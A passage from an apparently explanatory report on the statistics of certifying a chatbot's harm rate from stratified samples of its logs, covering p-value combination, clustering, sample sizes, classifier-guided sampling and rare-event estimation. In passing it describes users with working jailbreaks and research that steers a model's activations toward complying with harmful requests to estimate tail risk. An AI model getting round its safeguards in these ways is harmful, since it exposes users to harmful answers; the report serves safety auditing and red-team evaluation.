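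The audit of the chatbot would go wrong in the same way. The next table assumes a proportional sample from a chatbot whose harm rate is exactly 0.1%, with violations spread evenly.

| Outputs | Most violations allowed, normal interval | False certificates | Most violations allowed, binomial test | False certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 19.9% | 0 | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 6.7% | 4 | 2.9% |
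| 30,000 | 22 | 8.1% | 20 | 3.5% |

The normal interval allows only one or two more violations than the binomial test, but it breaks the error guarantee at every sample size shown. The paper *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008), which deals with systems that rarely violate their requirements, also warns that the true coverage of normal intervals can be well below the stated level even in very large samples.

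In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that error bars based on the same normal approximation are adequate for language model benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually far too narrow for small, specialised ones. A harm audit can have this problem even with thousands of examples, because the approximation depends on the expected number of violations. If the harm rate is at the 0.1% limit, 3,000 outputs contain only three violations on average.

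*One-sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (Kott and Liu, 2009) improves one-sided intervals from stratified samples with an Edgeworth expansion, which adjusts the normal curve for skewness. The improved intervals are still large-sample approximations, so they can't guarantee the error rate of an audit expected to find three violations.

Normal intervals also fail if the auditor keeps checking them. Hait simulated comparisons between two equally good systems, computed an ordinary 95% interval after each batch, and stopped as soon as the interval favoured the first system. This happened in 16.4% of 10,000 runs, compared with the 2.5% expected from a single check.

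The weighted average is still a sensible estimate of the harm rate, particularly when an auditor has found dozens of violations through unequal sampling. The auditor can report the average with a normal interval to describe the data, and use an exact test to decide whether to certify.

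## Whether the strata are independent

Fisher's function, multiplication and the pooled binomial test all assume that the samples from different strata are independent. In an audit of last month's logs, only the auditor's random draws have to be independent, and the auditor controls those. The assumption can therefore hold for the chatbot even though one model answers users in all four markets and a fault in it can cause violations in all of them.

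### Independent draws from a faulty model

When the audit starts, the ten million answers are already in the logs, and whether each one is a violation is fixed. The only randomness is in which answers the auditor picks to read. Spertus and colleagues build their tests on this basis, with a random sample drawn from each stratum independently of the others.

Suppose one bad update caused 2,500 violations in each market, which puts the harm rate at exactly 0.1%. If the auditor draws 3,000 outputs in proportion to traffic, each market's sample has a 47% chance of being clean. With fresh random numbers for each market, a clean sample from A doesn't affect which outputs the auditor picks from D, so the chance that all four samples are clean is 0.47⁴, or 5%. The shared cause affects how many violations each market has, but the search over splits already allows for every combination of those counts.

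A claim about future outputs is different because those outputs are still uncertain. Suppose each month has a one in ten chance of a bad update that makes 1% of answers harmful in every market, and that otherwise no answers are harmful. The long-run harm rate is 0.1%, but in nine months out of ten every sample will be clean, no matter how many outputs the auditor reads. A certificate for one of those months would be correct about that month's logs but wrong as a claim that the long-run rate is below 0.1%. The auditor would make that wrong claim at least 90% of the time.

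All the outputs in a month share the same update, so learning how often bad updates occur takes more months, not more markets or larger samples. Showing with 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than one month in ten takes 29 months without one, assuming the months are independent and the company's release process stays the same. A shared prompt template, or an attack that works in every language, would also link the markets.

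### How an audit can link the strata

Auditors can lose independence by sampling people or conversations instead of outputs. Suppose the strata are four product surfaces with equal traffic, and everyone uses all four equally. The auditor picks 750 users at random and reads one answer to each user on each surface, 3,000 in all. If one user in a thousand has a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards) and receives only harmful answers, the harm rate is 0.1%. The probability that the auditor misses all of those users, and so sees a clean sample, is 0.999^750, or 47%. The pooled test assumes 5%, the probability for 3,000 independent answers. Drawing outputs separately from each surface's log would solve the problem, even if the same user appeared twice.

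Reusing random numbers can have a similar effect. Suppose the auditor reads market A's answers at 1,800 random times in the month, then uses the first 750, 300 and 150 of those times for B, C and D. If a fault made every answer harmful for 43 minutes, about a thousandth of the month, all four samples would contain no harmful answers whenever the 1,800 times missed those minutes. With steady traffic, the chance of this is 16.5%, compared with 5% if the auditor generates new random times for each market.

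An auditor might also decide how much to sample in one market after seeing the results from another. This makes the samples dependent, but it doesn't always invalidate the test. If the auditor finishes market A, chooses market B's sample size, and never returns to A, B's p-value is still valid given everything seen in A, so Fisher's function keeps its guarantee. Wendell and Schmee's test and the pooled test may not, because they compute one probability from all the samples, and the auditor could choose the sample size for B that makes passing most likely given A's result.

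If an auditor draws more outputs from stratum A after seeing the combined p-value, they are repeating a fixed-sample test, which raises the error rate. To avoid this, Ottoboni and colleagues advise using sequential tests or adjusting the limit at each step. The bound in *CleanScore* also assumes independent sampling across strata. It allows auditors to set the sample sizes from pilot data but not from the final audit results.

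Sequential tests let earlier results guide the sampling, as long as the auditor makes each choice before seeing the next label. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes dataset-label audits that follow this rule with 9 to 964 strata.

### Sorting outputs afterwards and sharing a judge

An auditor can still treat the strata as independent after drawing outputs at random from all traffic and sorting them into markets afterwards. Suppose 3,000 outputs split into 1,823, 741, 290 and 146 across markets A to D. These counts depend on one another, since more outputs from A leave fewer for D. But given the counts, every possible set of 1,823 outputs from A is equally likely to occur with every possible set of 146 from D. The four samples are therefore independent given the counts, and the auditor can compute each p-value from the actual count. This works only if the auditor defines the markets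 without looking at which outputs are violations. The pooled test is also valid for this sample and usually needs fewer outputs.

The strata also remain independent when one person or model judges the outputs from every market, provided the judge would give each output the same label whenever it came up. The labels are then a fixed list, just like the outputs, and labelling errors bias the measured harm rate without making the strata dependent. A judge who became stricter in D after finding a violation in A would make them dependent, because D's labels would depend on which outputs the auditor drew from A. Judging each output without knowledge of the others removes this problem, but shuffling the outputs before judging them doesn't.

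### Clusters within a stratum

Violations often occur in clusters. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for signs of psychological risk in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations. The same risk factor tended to recur in the next reply, and different factors appeared together in one reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as they would if independent. Users also return for more conversations. In *RAW* (2026), a study of how chatbot refusals affect users, 92.9% of the 36,410 conversations in the largest group of data came from an internet address with more than one conversation in the group. The paper notes that treating these conversations as independent makes the standard errors too small.

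Clustering of harmful answers within conversations matters when the auditor draws whole conversations and counts every answer as a separate draw. It doesn't affect an audit that draws individual outputs at random from a closed log. Suppose the auditor reads 300 random conversations of ten answers each. If one conversation in a thousand consists entirely of harmful answers and the rest are clean, the harm rate is 0.1%, and the chance that the sample contains no harmful answers is 0.999^300, or 74%. The binomial formula, which treats the 3,000 answers as independent, gives 5%.

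This error is in the stratum's own p-value, so independence between the strata can't correct it. *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (Yang and Xue, 2026) gives an example in which the tests are completely independent, but the combined test still fails because each p-value comes from the wrong distribution.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

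1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same cluster. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives an effective sample size. If each affected conversation of ten contains five harmful answers, ρ is about 4/9 and the design effect is 5, so 3,000 answers are worth about 600. The loss can be much larger. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) studied 25,028 partial answers to 500 questions and found a design effect of 30.8 for an estimated score cutoff, which leaves an effective sample of about 810.

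According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula is only a rough approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, not its whole distribution. In low-harm audits, there is also the difficulty that a sample with no violations provides no information about whether violations cluster, so the auditor would have to take ρ from somewhere else.

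The same paper gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts with five responses each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the harm rate per response. For one of the four prompts, about half the sampled responses were harmful.

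An auditor who has to sample conversations can still get a valid test by picking each conversation with probability proportional to its number of answers and scoring it by the share of those answers that are violations. The expected score equals the harm rate, because a conversation with m_c answers and y_c violations contributes (m_c/M) × (y_c/m_c) = y_c/M, where M is the number of answers in the log. Each conversation counts as one draw, however many answers it contains, and 2,995 clean conversations give the usual certificate at r = 0.1%. Reading every answer in those conversations gives no stronger guarantee than reading one random answer from each.

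### How far the error rate can rise

If the strata are dependent, Fisher's function can certify too often. An extreme case is when all S p-values are always identical. Fisher's statistic is then −2S ln p, and the test rejects a split when this reaches c, the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with 2S degrees of freedom. Solving for p gives

p ≤ e^(−c/(2S))

A single p-value that is uniform between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition with probability e^(−c/(2S)), so this is the true error rate. For four strata, c is 15.51 and the error rate is e^(−1.94), or 14.4%. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the same expression as the cutoff for the geometric mean of independent p-values.

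Other kinds of dependence can raise the error rate more. With two strata, Fisher's test rejects if the product of the p-values is at most 0.0933². Suppose that whenever the first p-value is below 0.187, the second is 0.187 minus the first. The product of two numbers that add up to 0.187 is largest when they are equal, at about 0.0933², so the test always rejects in these cases and its error rate is 18.7%. For more strata, the exact constants in *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) give the largest possible error rate.

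| Number of strata | Chi-square cutoff, c | Error rate with identical p-values | Largest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.49 | 9.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 12.59 | 12.3% | 31% |
| 4 | 15.51 | 14.4% | 38% |
| 10 | 31.41 | 20.8% | 57% |

These are error rates for continuous p-values. The error rate of the chatbot's audit has a lower ceiling if the auditor draws the minimum of about 7,750 outputs in proportion to traffic, because the audit then passes only if none of them is a violation. When the harm rate is at the limit, the four markets' samples contain 7.75 violations in total on average, so at least one market's sample must average 1.94 or more. That sample has no violations at most 14.4% of the time, so the audit passes at most 14.4% of the time.

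The more efficient tests have less protection against dependence between strata. Multiplication and the pooled test can certify after 2,995 clean outputs, when only three violations are expected. With 2,500 violations in each market, each market's sample has a 47% chance of being clean. If the samples were always clean together, the error rate would also be 47%, as it was when the auditor picked users instead of outputs.

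### What the repairs cost

The easiest fix is to redraw the samples, using separate random numbers for each stratum. If the samples can't be redrawn, for instance because the company has deleted the logs, the auditor can use a combining rule that is valid under any dependence between strata, provided each stratum's own test is valid.

To compare the rules, suppose all four samples are clean and proportional to traffic. For a given split, let a_s = n_sπ_s be the expected number of violations in the sample from market s. The p-value for that market is approximately e^(−a_s), and the four values of a_s add up to nr whatever the split. Assuming independence, Fisher's function requires nr to reach half of 15.51, which takes about 7.8/r outputs.

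**Averaged e-values.** Vovk and Wang (2019) explain in *E-values* that the average of several e-values is an e-value under any dependence, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. By Markov's inequality, this average reaches 20 with probability at most 5% if the split is true. If the auditor bets everything, a clean sample from market s gives an e-value of e^(a_s). The average is smallest when the four values of a_s are equal, so the worst split gives e^(nr/4). Setting this to 20 gives n = (4 ln 20)/r, or about 12/r outputs.

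**The geometric mean.** Vovk and Wang's earlier paper shows that e (2.718) times the geometric mean of the p-values is a valid p-value under any dependence. Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining exchangeable p-values*, trace rules of this kind back to averaged e-values, and the argument is short. Give each p-value a score of ln(α/p)/α if it is below α, and zero otherwise. The average score of a uniform p-value is

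(1/α) ∫ ln(α/p) dp = 1, integrating from 0 to α

so the score is an e-value. If the geometric mean is at most α/e, the average of ln(α/p_s) is at least 1, and the average score is at least 1/α. This happens with probability at most α. For the chatbot, the geometric mean is e^(−nr/4) for every split, and multiplying it by e gives 0.05 when nr = 4(1 + ln 20), or about 16/r outputs.

The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by four. The result is a valid p-value because the probability that any of the four is at most α/4 is at most α. The smallest p-value is largest when all four are equal, so the condition is 4e^(−nr/4) ≤ 0.05. This requires n ≥ (4 ln 80)/r, or about 17.5/r outputs. Wright's method with its Bonferroni adjustment needs the same number.

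| Rule | Valid if strata are dependent? | Clean outputs, four markets | Clean outputs, ten markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's function | No | 7,750 | 15,700 |
| Averaged e-values | Yes | 11,980 | 29,960 |
| e times the geometric mean | Yes | 15,980 | 39,960 |
| Bonferroni | Yes | 17,530 | 52,980 |

At r = 0.1% and α = 5%, a rule that is valid under every dependence between the strata needs at least about 12/r clean outputs to certify from four proportional samples. If each market has a quarter of the violations and the samples are always clean together, the chance that all n outputs are clean is about e^(−nr/4), which doesn't fall to 5% until n reaches about 12/r. No such rule can therefore improve on averaged e-values in this case.

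An audit needs a more cautious bet if it is to survive a violation. For an auditor who bets half, the product of the four fortunes must reach 20⁴, or 160,000, to guarantee an average of 20, because the average is lowest when the fortunes are equal. That takes about (24 + 1.4y)/r outputs after y violations. The chatbot's auditor would need about 24,000 clean outputs, or 25,400 outputs with one violation. If the strata were independent, the auditor could multiply the fortunes and would need 5,990 or 7,370. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) proves that averages also remain valid when researchers check the evidence continuously.

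The "price for validity", as Chen and colleagues call it, is the ratio of the cutoff that assumes a form of dependence to the cutoff that is valid under any dependence. For the geometric mean of four p-values, the cutoff falls from 14.4% under independence to about 1.9% under any dependence, a ratio of nearly eight. The sample only has to double to meet the lower cutoff, because each clean output lowers the p-values by a roughly constant factor.

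### Simulation and newer combining rules

For correlated tests, Ottoboni and colleagues recommend calibration by simulation, possibly with a combining function other than Fisher's. This is practical when the dependence comes from the sampling plan. An auditor who reused random times can repeat the same plan thousands of times on an artificial log and count how often it leads to certification. But the result depends on where the violations are in the artificial log, so the auditor has to find the worst arrangement rather than just a plausible one. Yang and Xue likewise note that Fisher's method typically needs the joint distribution of the p-values or a lot of resampling. If the audit found no violations, resampling its data doesn't help, because the new samples won't contain any either.

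Several newer rules are designed to avoid simulation and to be less conservative than Bonferroni. The harmonic mean method averages the reciprocals of the p-values. The Cauchy combination test converts each p-value into a score from the Cauchy distribution, so that very small p-values get very large scores. Gui, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* that the harmonic mean and a truncated version of the Cauchy test are valid under a wide range of dependence, but only in the limit as α approaches zero. Yang and Xue extend such results to approximate p-values, again in a limit. Neither result guarantees an error rate of at most 5% for an audit with four markets and α fixed at 5%.

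The original Cauchy test can't certify the chatbot because, like Liptak's function, it assigns a score of minus infinity to a p-value of 1. Truncation fixes this. The harmonic mean doesn't have this problem, and with clean samples it would need about 12/r outputs if the auditor ignored the correction for dependence. Averaged e-values need the same number, because a clean sample's e-value is the reciprocal of its p-value when the auditor bets everything. With Vovk and Wang's exact correction for four strata, which guarantees the 5% error rate for any p-values, the harmonic mean needs about 16.7/r outputs.

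Gasparin and colleagues found that adding randomness can reduce the number of clean outputs an audit needs. Their rule replaces the factor e in the geometric mean method with e^U, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that the auditor draws independently of the data. The chatbot's audit would then need between 12/r and 16/r clean outputs depending on U, with an average of 14/r. The error guarantee still holds, but two auditors with identical samples could reach opposite decisions, which a regulator may find hard to accept. Averaged e-values need only 12/r in the same case, without randomness.

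## Whether the samples are large enough

If the strata are independent and no sampled output is a violation, Fisher's function certifies once the sample size reaches half the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with 2S degrees of freedom, divided by r. The table assumes proportional sampling and 95% confidence.

| Strata | No violations | At r = 0.1% | At r = 0.001% | One violation | Two violations in one stratum |
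|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/r | 2,995 | 300,000 | 4.7/r | 6.3/r |
| 2 | 4.7/r | 4,740 | 474,000 | 6.8/r | 8.6/r |
| 3 | 6.3/r | 6,300 | 630,000 | 8.6/r | 10.5/r |
| 4 | 7.8/r | 7,750 | 775,000 | 10.2/r | 12.2/r |
| 5 | 9.2/r | 9,150 | 915,000 | 11.7/r | 13.9/r |
| 10 | 15.7/r | 15,700 | 1,570,000 | 18.7/r | 21.2/r |
| 20 | 27.9/r | 27,900 | 2,790,000 | 31.4/r | 34.3/r |

Each numerator is the number of violations that the sample would contain on average if the harm rate were exactly r. With twenty strata, the auditor has to draw enough outputs to expect 28 violations at that rate, and then find none.

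A violation makes the worst split easy to find. Under proportional sampling and at low rates, that split puts every violation in the stratum where the auditor found one, because the evidence is weakest there. The other strata then have p-values of 1. If the auditor expects m violations at the limit, the remaining p-value is e^(−m)(1 + m), so with four strata m has to satisfy

m − ln(1 + m) = 7.75

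which gives m = 10.2, whichever market the violation came from. Two violations in different markets are slightly cheaper than two in the same one, at 11.6/r instead of 12.2/r.

The smallest sample that can certify a chatbot will often fail to certify a good one, because it must contain no violations. If the true harm rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, the minimum sample of 7,750 outputs from four markets will meet that condition only 46% of the time. An auditor who draws 12,230 outputs and allows up to two violations will certify the same chatbot 87% of the time. With twenty strata, the minimum sample of 27,900 would contain no violations only 6% of the time.

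*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing reinforcement-learning policies, recommends enlarging a sample only while early results suggest that certification is still feasible. This saves work, but the paper's Clopper–Pearson bounds (the exact binomial limits) assume a sample size chosen in advance, so an auditor who does this needs a sequential test.

When the limit is very low, the required sample size also depends noticeably on the size of the log. In a log of one million outputs, 0.001% is ten violations, and a single clean sample of about 259,000 is enough instead of 300,000.

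Public safety benchmarks are much smaller than any of these samples. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the largest of eight suites has 2,100 prompts, and a run with no harmful answers would rule out only rates above 0.14%. A model that answered harmfully 0.1% of the time would give no harmful answers in 73% of runs through the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark. Seven of the eight suites are large enough for a limit of 1%.

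Developers' own reports of zero failures can be even harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one such result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task, and Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted up to 30 times. Neither count can go into the formula as a number of independent outputs. If a developer reports 0% without a denominator, it may have rounded down a small nonzero rate.

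### Six thousand clean outputs from four markets

Suppose the chatbot's auditor can read at most 6,000 outputs and finds no violations in them. The harm rate the auditor can certify depends heavily on where the outputs came from.

| Sampling plan | Smallest n_s/w_s | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Violations still possible among ten million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 from each market, Fisher's function | 2,500 | 0.31% | 31,000 |
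| 3,600 / 1,500 / 600 / 300, Fisher's function | 6,000 | 0.13% | 13,000 |
| One sample of all traffic | 6,000 | 0.05% | 5,000 |

The first bound is about six times the last, for two reasons. Market A has 60% of the traffic but only 25% of the sample when all markets are sampled equally, which multiplies the bound by 2.4. Fisher's function multiplies it by another 2.6 because it requires 7.75 expected violations instead of 3.0. Proportional sampling removes the first factor, and using the pooled test on the proportional sample removes the second.

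As with the samples of 750, the worst split for equal samples puts every violation in market A, where violations are easiest to miss because n_s/w_s is smallest. Another 1,000 violations in A would add only 0.25 on average to its sample of 1,500, while another 1,000 in D would add three to D's sample. The ratio n_s/w_s is the size of the unstratified sample that would contain, on average, the same number of outputs from that stratum. For finding violations in A, reading 1,500 outputs from A is like drawing 2,500 from all traffic, and the 4,500 outputs from the other markets don't help.

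The ratio also determines how much finding a violation raises the bound. With equal samples, one violation in A raises it from 0.31% to 0.41%, while one in D, where each sampled output represents far less traffic, raises it by less than 0.001 percentage points.

When strata are small enough to fill up with violations, the worst split spreads the violations across more strata. In *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, Stark works through a case with 100 strata of 100 items each. The samples range from 5 to 54 items, and each contains one violation. The worst split assigns 76 violations to each of the two least-sampled strata and one to each of the most heavily sampled strata. The resulting bound is 1,384 violations among the 10,000 items, compared with 3,198 from Wright's method.

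### Strata without a sample

A stratum with no sample blocks any certificate below its own traffic share, because all its outputs might be violations.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) proves a similar result for software. The method divides a program's possible inputs into regions and estimates how often the program fails in each. To bound the error, it adds the statistical uncertainty in the sampled regions to the full probability of the regions that were neither sampled nor resolved by proof.

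An auditor can make up for a small gap in coverage with a larger sample. If the auditor can't see 0.04% of the chatbot's traffic, the rest has to contribute less than 0.06% to stay within a limit of 0.1%. A pooled test then needs about 4,990 clean outputs instead of 2,995. If the missing share is 2%, the auditor can certify only the traffic that the logs cover, and the certificate should say so.

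### Outputs that a classifier has flagged

Companies often run classifiers that flag suspicious outputs. Reading more of the flagged outputs, and fewer of the ones that look harmless, works well for estimating a harm rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Pinterest samples each item with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, then reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Across three policy areas, the method raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

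In a simulation with 10,000 draws, using the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but made the weights so uneven that the effective sample size was 8% of the number of draws. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the original score. Dobi and colleagues recommend the mildest tilt toward high-scoring outputs that finds enough violations.

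These gains depend on the classifier giving most violations a high score. A worst-case certificate can't assume that, because it also has to reject the split in which all the violations are among the unflagged outputs. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that no item has a zero chance of selection. This keeps the estimate unbiased but helps little in the worst case. In the simulation, the constant is one millionth and the average score is about 0.2, so an item with a score of zero would be about 200,000 times less likely to be selected than an item with the average score and the same number of views.

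Suppose a classifier flags 1% of the chatbot's outputs, and the auditor reads 1,500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged ones without finding a violation. The smallest ratio of sample size to share of outputs is 1,500/0.99, or 1,515, so even the most efficient test gives an upper bound of 0.2%. If all 3,000 had come from general traffic and contained no violations, the bound would have been 0.1%. To certify a rate of at most 0.1% with the stratified sample, the auditor needs at least 2,965 unflagged outputs with no violations, regardless of how many flagged ones they read.

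Reading the flagged outputs is more useful when many of them are violations. Suppose reviewers read all 100,000 flagged outputs and find 5,000 violations, half the number the limit allows. The auditor still has to show that the unflagged outputs contain fewer than 5,000 more, which takes a sample of about 5,930 unflagged outputs with no violations. If the classifier has caught every violation, this audit is certain to pass. A pooled sample of 5,930 from the same chatbot would contain three violations on average and would pass only about 20% of the time.

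### Outputs known to be clean

An auditor can leave a stratum out of the search if there is proof that it contains no violations. A classifier's low score doesn't provide that proof, because it is only a prediction. If a share s of traffic is proven clean, the auditor samples the rest and multiplies the upper bound on its harm rate by 1 − s to get the bound for all traffic. The required sample size shrinks by the same factor, 1 − s.

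Ray and Thakkar obtain such proofs with a solver that checks whether every input in a region follows the same path through the program. In one example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of its use. A single call to the solver rules out failures in the other 99.43%, and each run inside the remaining region is then 176 times as informative as a run on a random input. With sampling alone, it would take three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs. If the solver had ruled out failures in the same share of inputs, about 17 million would be enough.

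Their tool works on deterministic programs with integer inputs, so it can't handle a chatbot's free-text answers. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot log is an output that exactly copies a text the auditor has already approved, such as a standard refusal. The written definition of harm must then depend on the text alone, since a standard refusal could be harmful in reply to an emergency. If 30% of outputs are such copies, the auditor needs about 2,100 clean outputs from the rest. But software can recognise the copies, so a sample of 2,995 from all traffic would also leave about 2,100 outputs to read. Removing the stratum therefore reduces the number of outputs the auditor must draw, but hardly changes the number they must read.

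Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, measured the savings in a setting where every check takes a lot of computation. They asked how often a random change to one stored weight in GPT-2's output layer would alter the model's predictions on 23,735 texts. They could prove that between 82% and 96.5% of the changes, depending on the test, would not alter the predictions. They therefore sampled only from the remaining changes and multiplied the rate they found by the share of all changes that remained.

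For the same expected squared error, this method took 82.3% to 96.7% fewer checks than sampling all possible changes. The 95% upper bounds improved less, by a factor of 1.12 to 4.58. The improvement was largest with 256 checks and smallest with 16,384, because at 16,384 both methods were approaching the true rate. These figures leave out the work of constructing the proof, and Eamaz and Soltanalian did not measure the time saved. Their audit concerned changes to weights, so the figures show how the arithmetic works but don't predict how many fewer checks a company would need on user traffic.

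### What the total leaves out

A large total sample can still contain very few outputs from a small market. In the proportional sample of 6,000, only 300 outputs come from market D. If all 300 are clean, the 95% upper bound on D's violation rate is about 1%, or about 5,000 violations among its 500,000 outputs.

The overall certificate doesn't tighten the bound for market D. If the chatbot's harm rate is below 0.05% and D has 5% of the traffic, D's rate could still be as high as 0.05% / 5%, which is again 1%. A market with 0.5% of the traffic would supply 30 outputs, and its bound would be 9.5%.

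### Merging strata

With Fisher's function, an auditor can recover much of the lost precision by merging strata. For the 6,000 proportionally allocated outputs, merging B, C and D into one stratum lowers the bound from 0.13% to 0.08%. Merging all four markets gives the pooled test, with its bound of 0.05%.

As with any pooled test, the auditor can add up the counts only if the sample is proportional within the merged stratum. If it isn't, the auditor can discard outputs at random until it is. Suppose there are 1,500 outputs from each of four markets. The auditor can keep all of A's and a random 625, 250 and 125 from B, C and D. These 2,500 outputs are proportional to traffic, and if they are all clean, the pooled test gives a bound of 0.12%, compared with 0.31% from Fisher's function on all 6,000. The auditor can still use the discarded outputs to bound each market's rate separately. For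 example, 1,500 clean outputs from D bound its rate at 0.2%.

The auditor must choose the groups, and any outputs to discard, without knowing which outputs are violations. Traffic shares, sample sizes and the languages reviewers read are legitimate reasons to merge markets, even late in the audit. Once the auditor has seen the labels, trying several groupings and reporting the lowest p-value amounts to running several tests. Four markets can be grouped in 15 ways, and ten markets in 115,975.

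An auditor who wants to choose among the 15 groupings after seeing the data could test each one at α/15. The pooled test would then need 5.7/r clean outputs instead of 3.0/r, so choosing the grouping beforehand requires fewer outputs. Eamaz and Soltanalian set a similar condition for their certificates, where anyone who uses the test data to choose what to certify must draw a fresh sample or accept a looser bound.

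Splitting strata during an audit raises the same problem. Ray and Thakkar's program divides regions as it runs, but they fix the maximum number of regions beforehand and share the permitted error equally among that many. With a maximum of 20 and α at 5%, each region gets 0.25%, and its bound after n clean outputs is about 6.0/n instead of 3.0/n. The bounds must also hold at every sample size, which widens them further.

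### Harms too rare to sample

At a limit of one in a million, the pooled test needs three million clean outputs. Several groups published methods in 2026 for measuring rarer events with far fewer samples, but most of these methods measure how often a model misbehaves on a single prompt.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tested. When the model chose the most likely next word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it instead generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

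Their method avoids drawing so many answers by making harmful ones more common and then correcting for the change. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes it towards complying with harmful requests, and draw k answers from this altered model. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is

(1/k) Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] h(x_i)

where p(x_i) and q(x_i) are the probabilities of answer x_i under the original and altered models, and h(x_i) is 1 if a judge model calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the altered model gives a thousand times as often as the original counts as a thousandth. The estimates matched those from repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

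Other methods reach the rare answers differently. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but keeps shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to become harmful. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also estimates an event's probability for a fixed input.

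These probabilities are not a deployed harm rate, which also depends on what users ask:

harm rate = Σ (share of traffic with prompt c) × (probability of a harmful answer to c)

The wording of a prompt can greatly change the second factor. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Qwen2.5-7B would answer harmfully was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst paraphrase. If one message in 10,000 made this request, it would add between 0.000002% and 0.0045% to the harm rate, depending on how users phrased it. The upper figure alone would exceed a limit of 0.001%.

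The same researchers also predicted the highest probability of harm among unseen prompts. The predictions were accurate, but the unseen prompts were drawn at random from the same set of paraphrases. The researchers left estimating frequencies in real use to future work. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

Ray and Thakkar point out that a certificate needs an upper bound that is valid at the sample size actually used, while rare-event methods usually report a single figure or an interval that is valid only for large samples. If the altered model almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original does produce, the estimate could be far too low without any sign of a problem in the sample.

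*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives guaranteed bounds on the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt, but its new bounds are lower bounds. Its algorithm treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at each token (a word or part of a word). It searches the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability, because the unexplored branches can only add to it.

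In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Phi-4 for the ingredients of nitroglycerin and gave each method 1,000 tokens. The search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The upper bound still came from ordinary sampling and was 26%, because 1,000 tokens is only about a dozen answers. A lower bound like this can show that a model sometimes gives harmful answers, but not that they are rare. The researchers plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts.

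Two other papers estimate how often rare events occur across many prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) measures how often prompts make a model use excessive computing resources. Both break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if a tenth of prompts reach the first level of severity, and a tenth of the prompts at each level also reach the next, then one in a million reach the sixth. This probability can be estimated without drawing a million prompts. The second paper states which distribution of prompts its probabilities refer to, which makes them easier to reproduce, but they apply to a chatbot's users only if the users' prompts follow the same distribution.

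An auditor with access to the logs could draw real prompts and estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each. This would remove the randomness in the model's answers but not in which prompts the auditor drew. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do. A sample of 1,000 prompts would miss all such prompts 99% of the time, however precisely the auditor estimated the probabilities for the sampled prompts. Without some assumption about where the dangerous prompts are, certifying a rate below 0.001% still takes about 300,000 prompts.

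## Whether the labels and logs support the certificate

Few auditors could pay people to read 300,000 outputs, so a language model will do most of the labelling when the limit on the harm rate is very low. OpenAI already uses such a model, called a judge, to measure how often ChatGPT misbehaves. Its samples are large enough for a certificate, but its figures don't show how many violations the judge missed or how often violations occur in the conversations OpenAI excluded.

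### Real replies and regenerated ones

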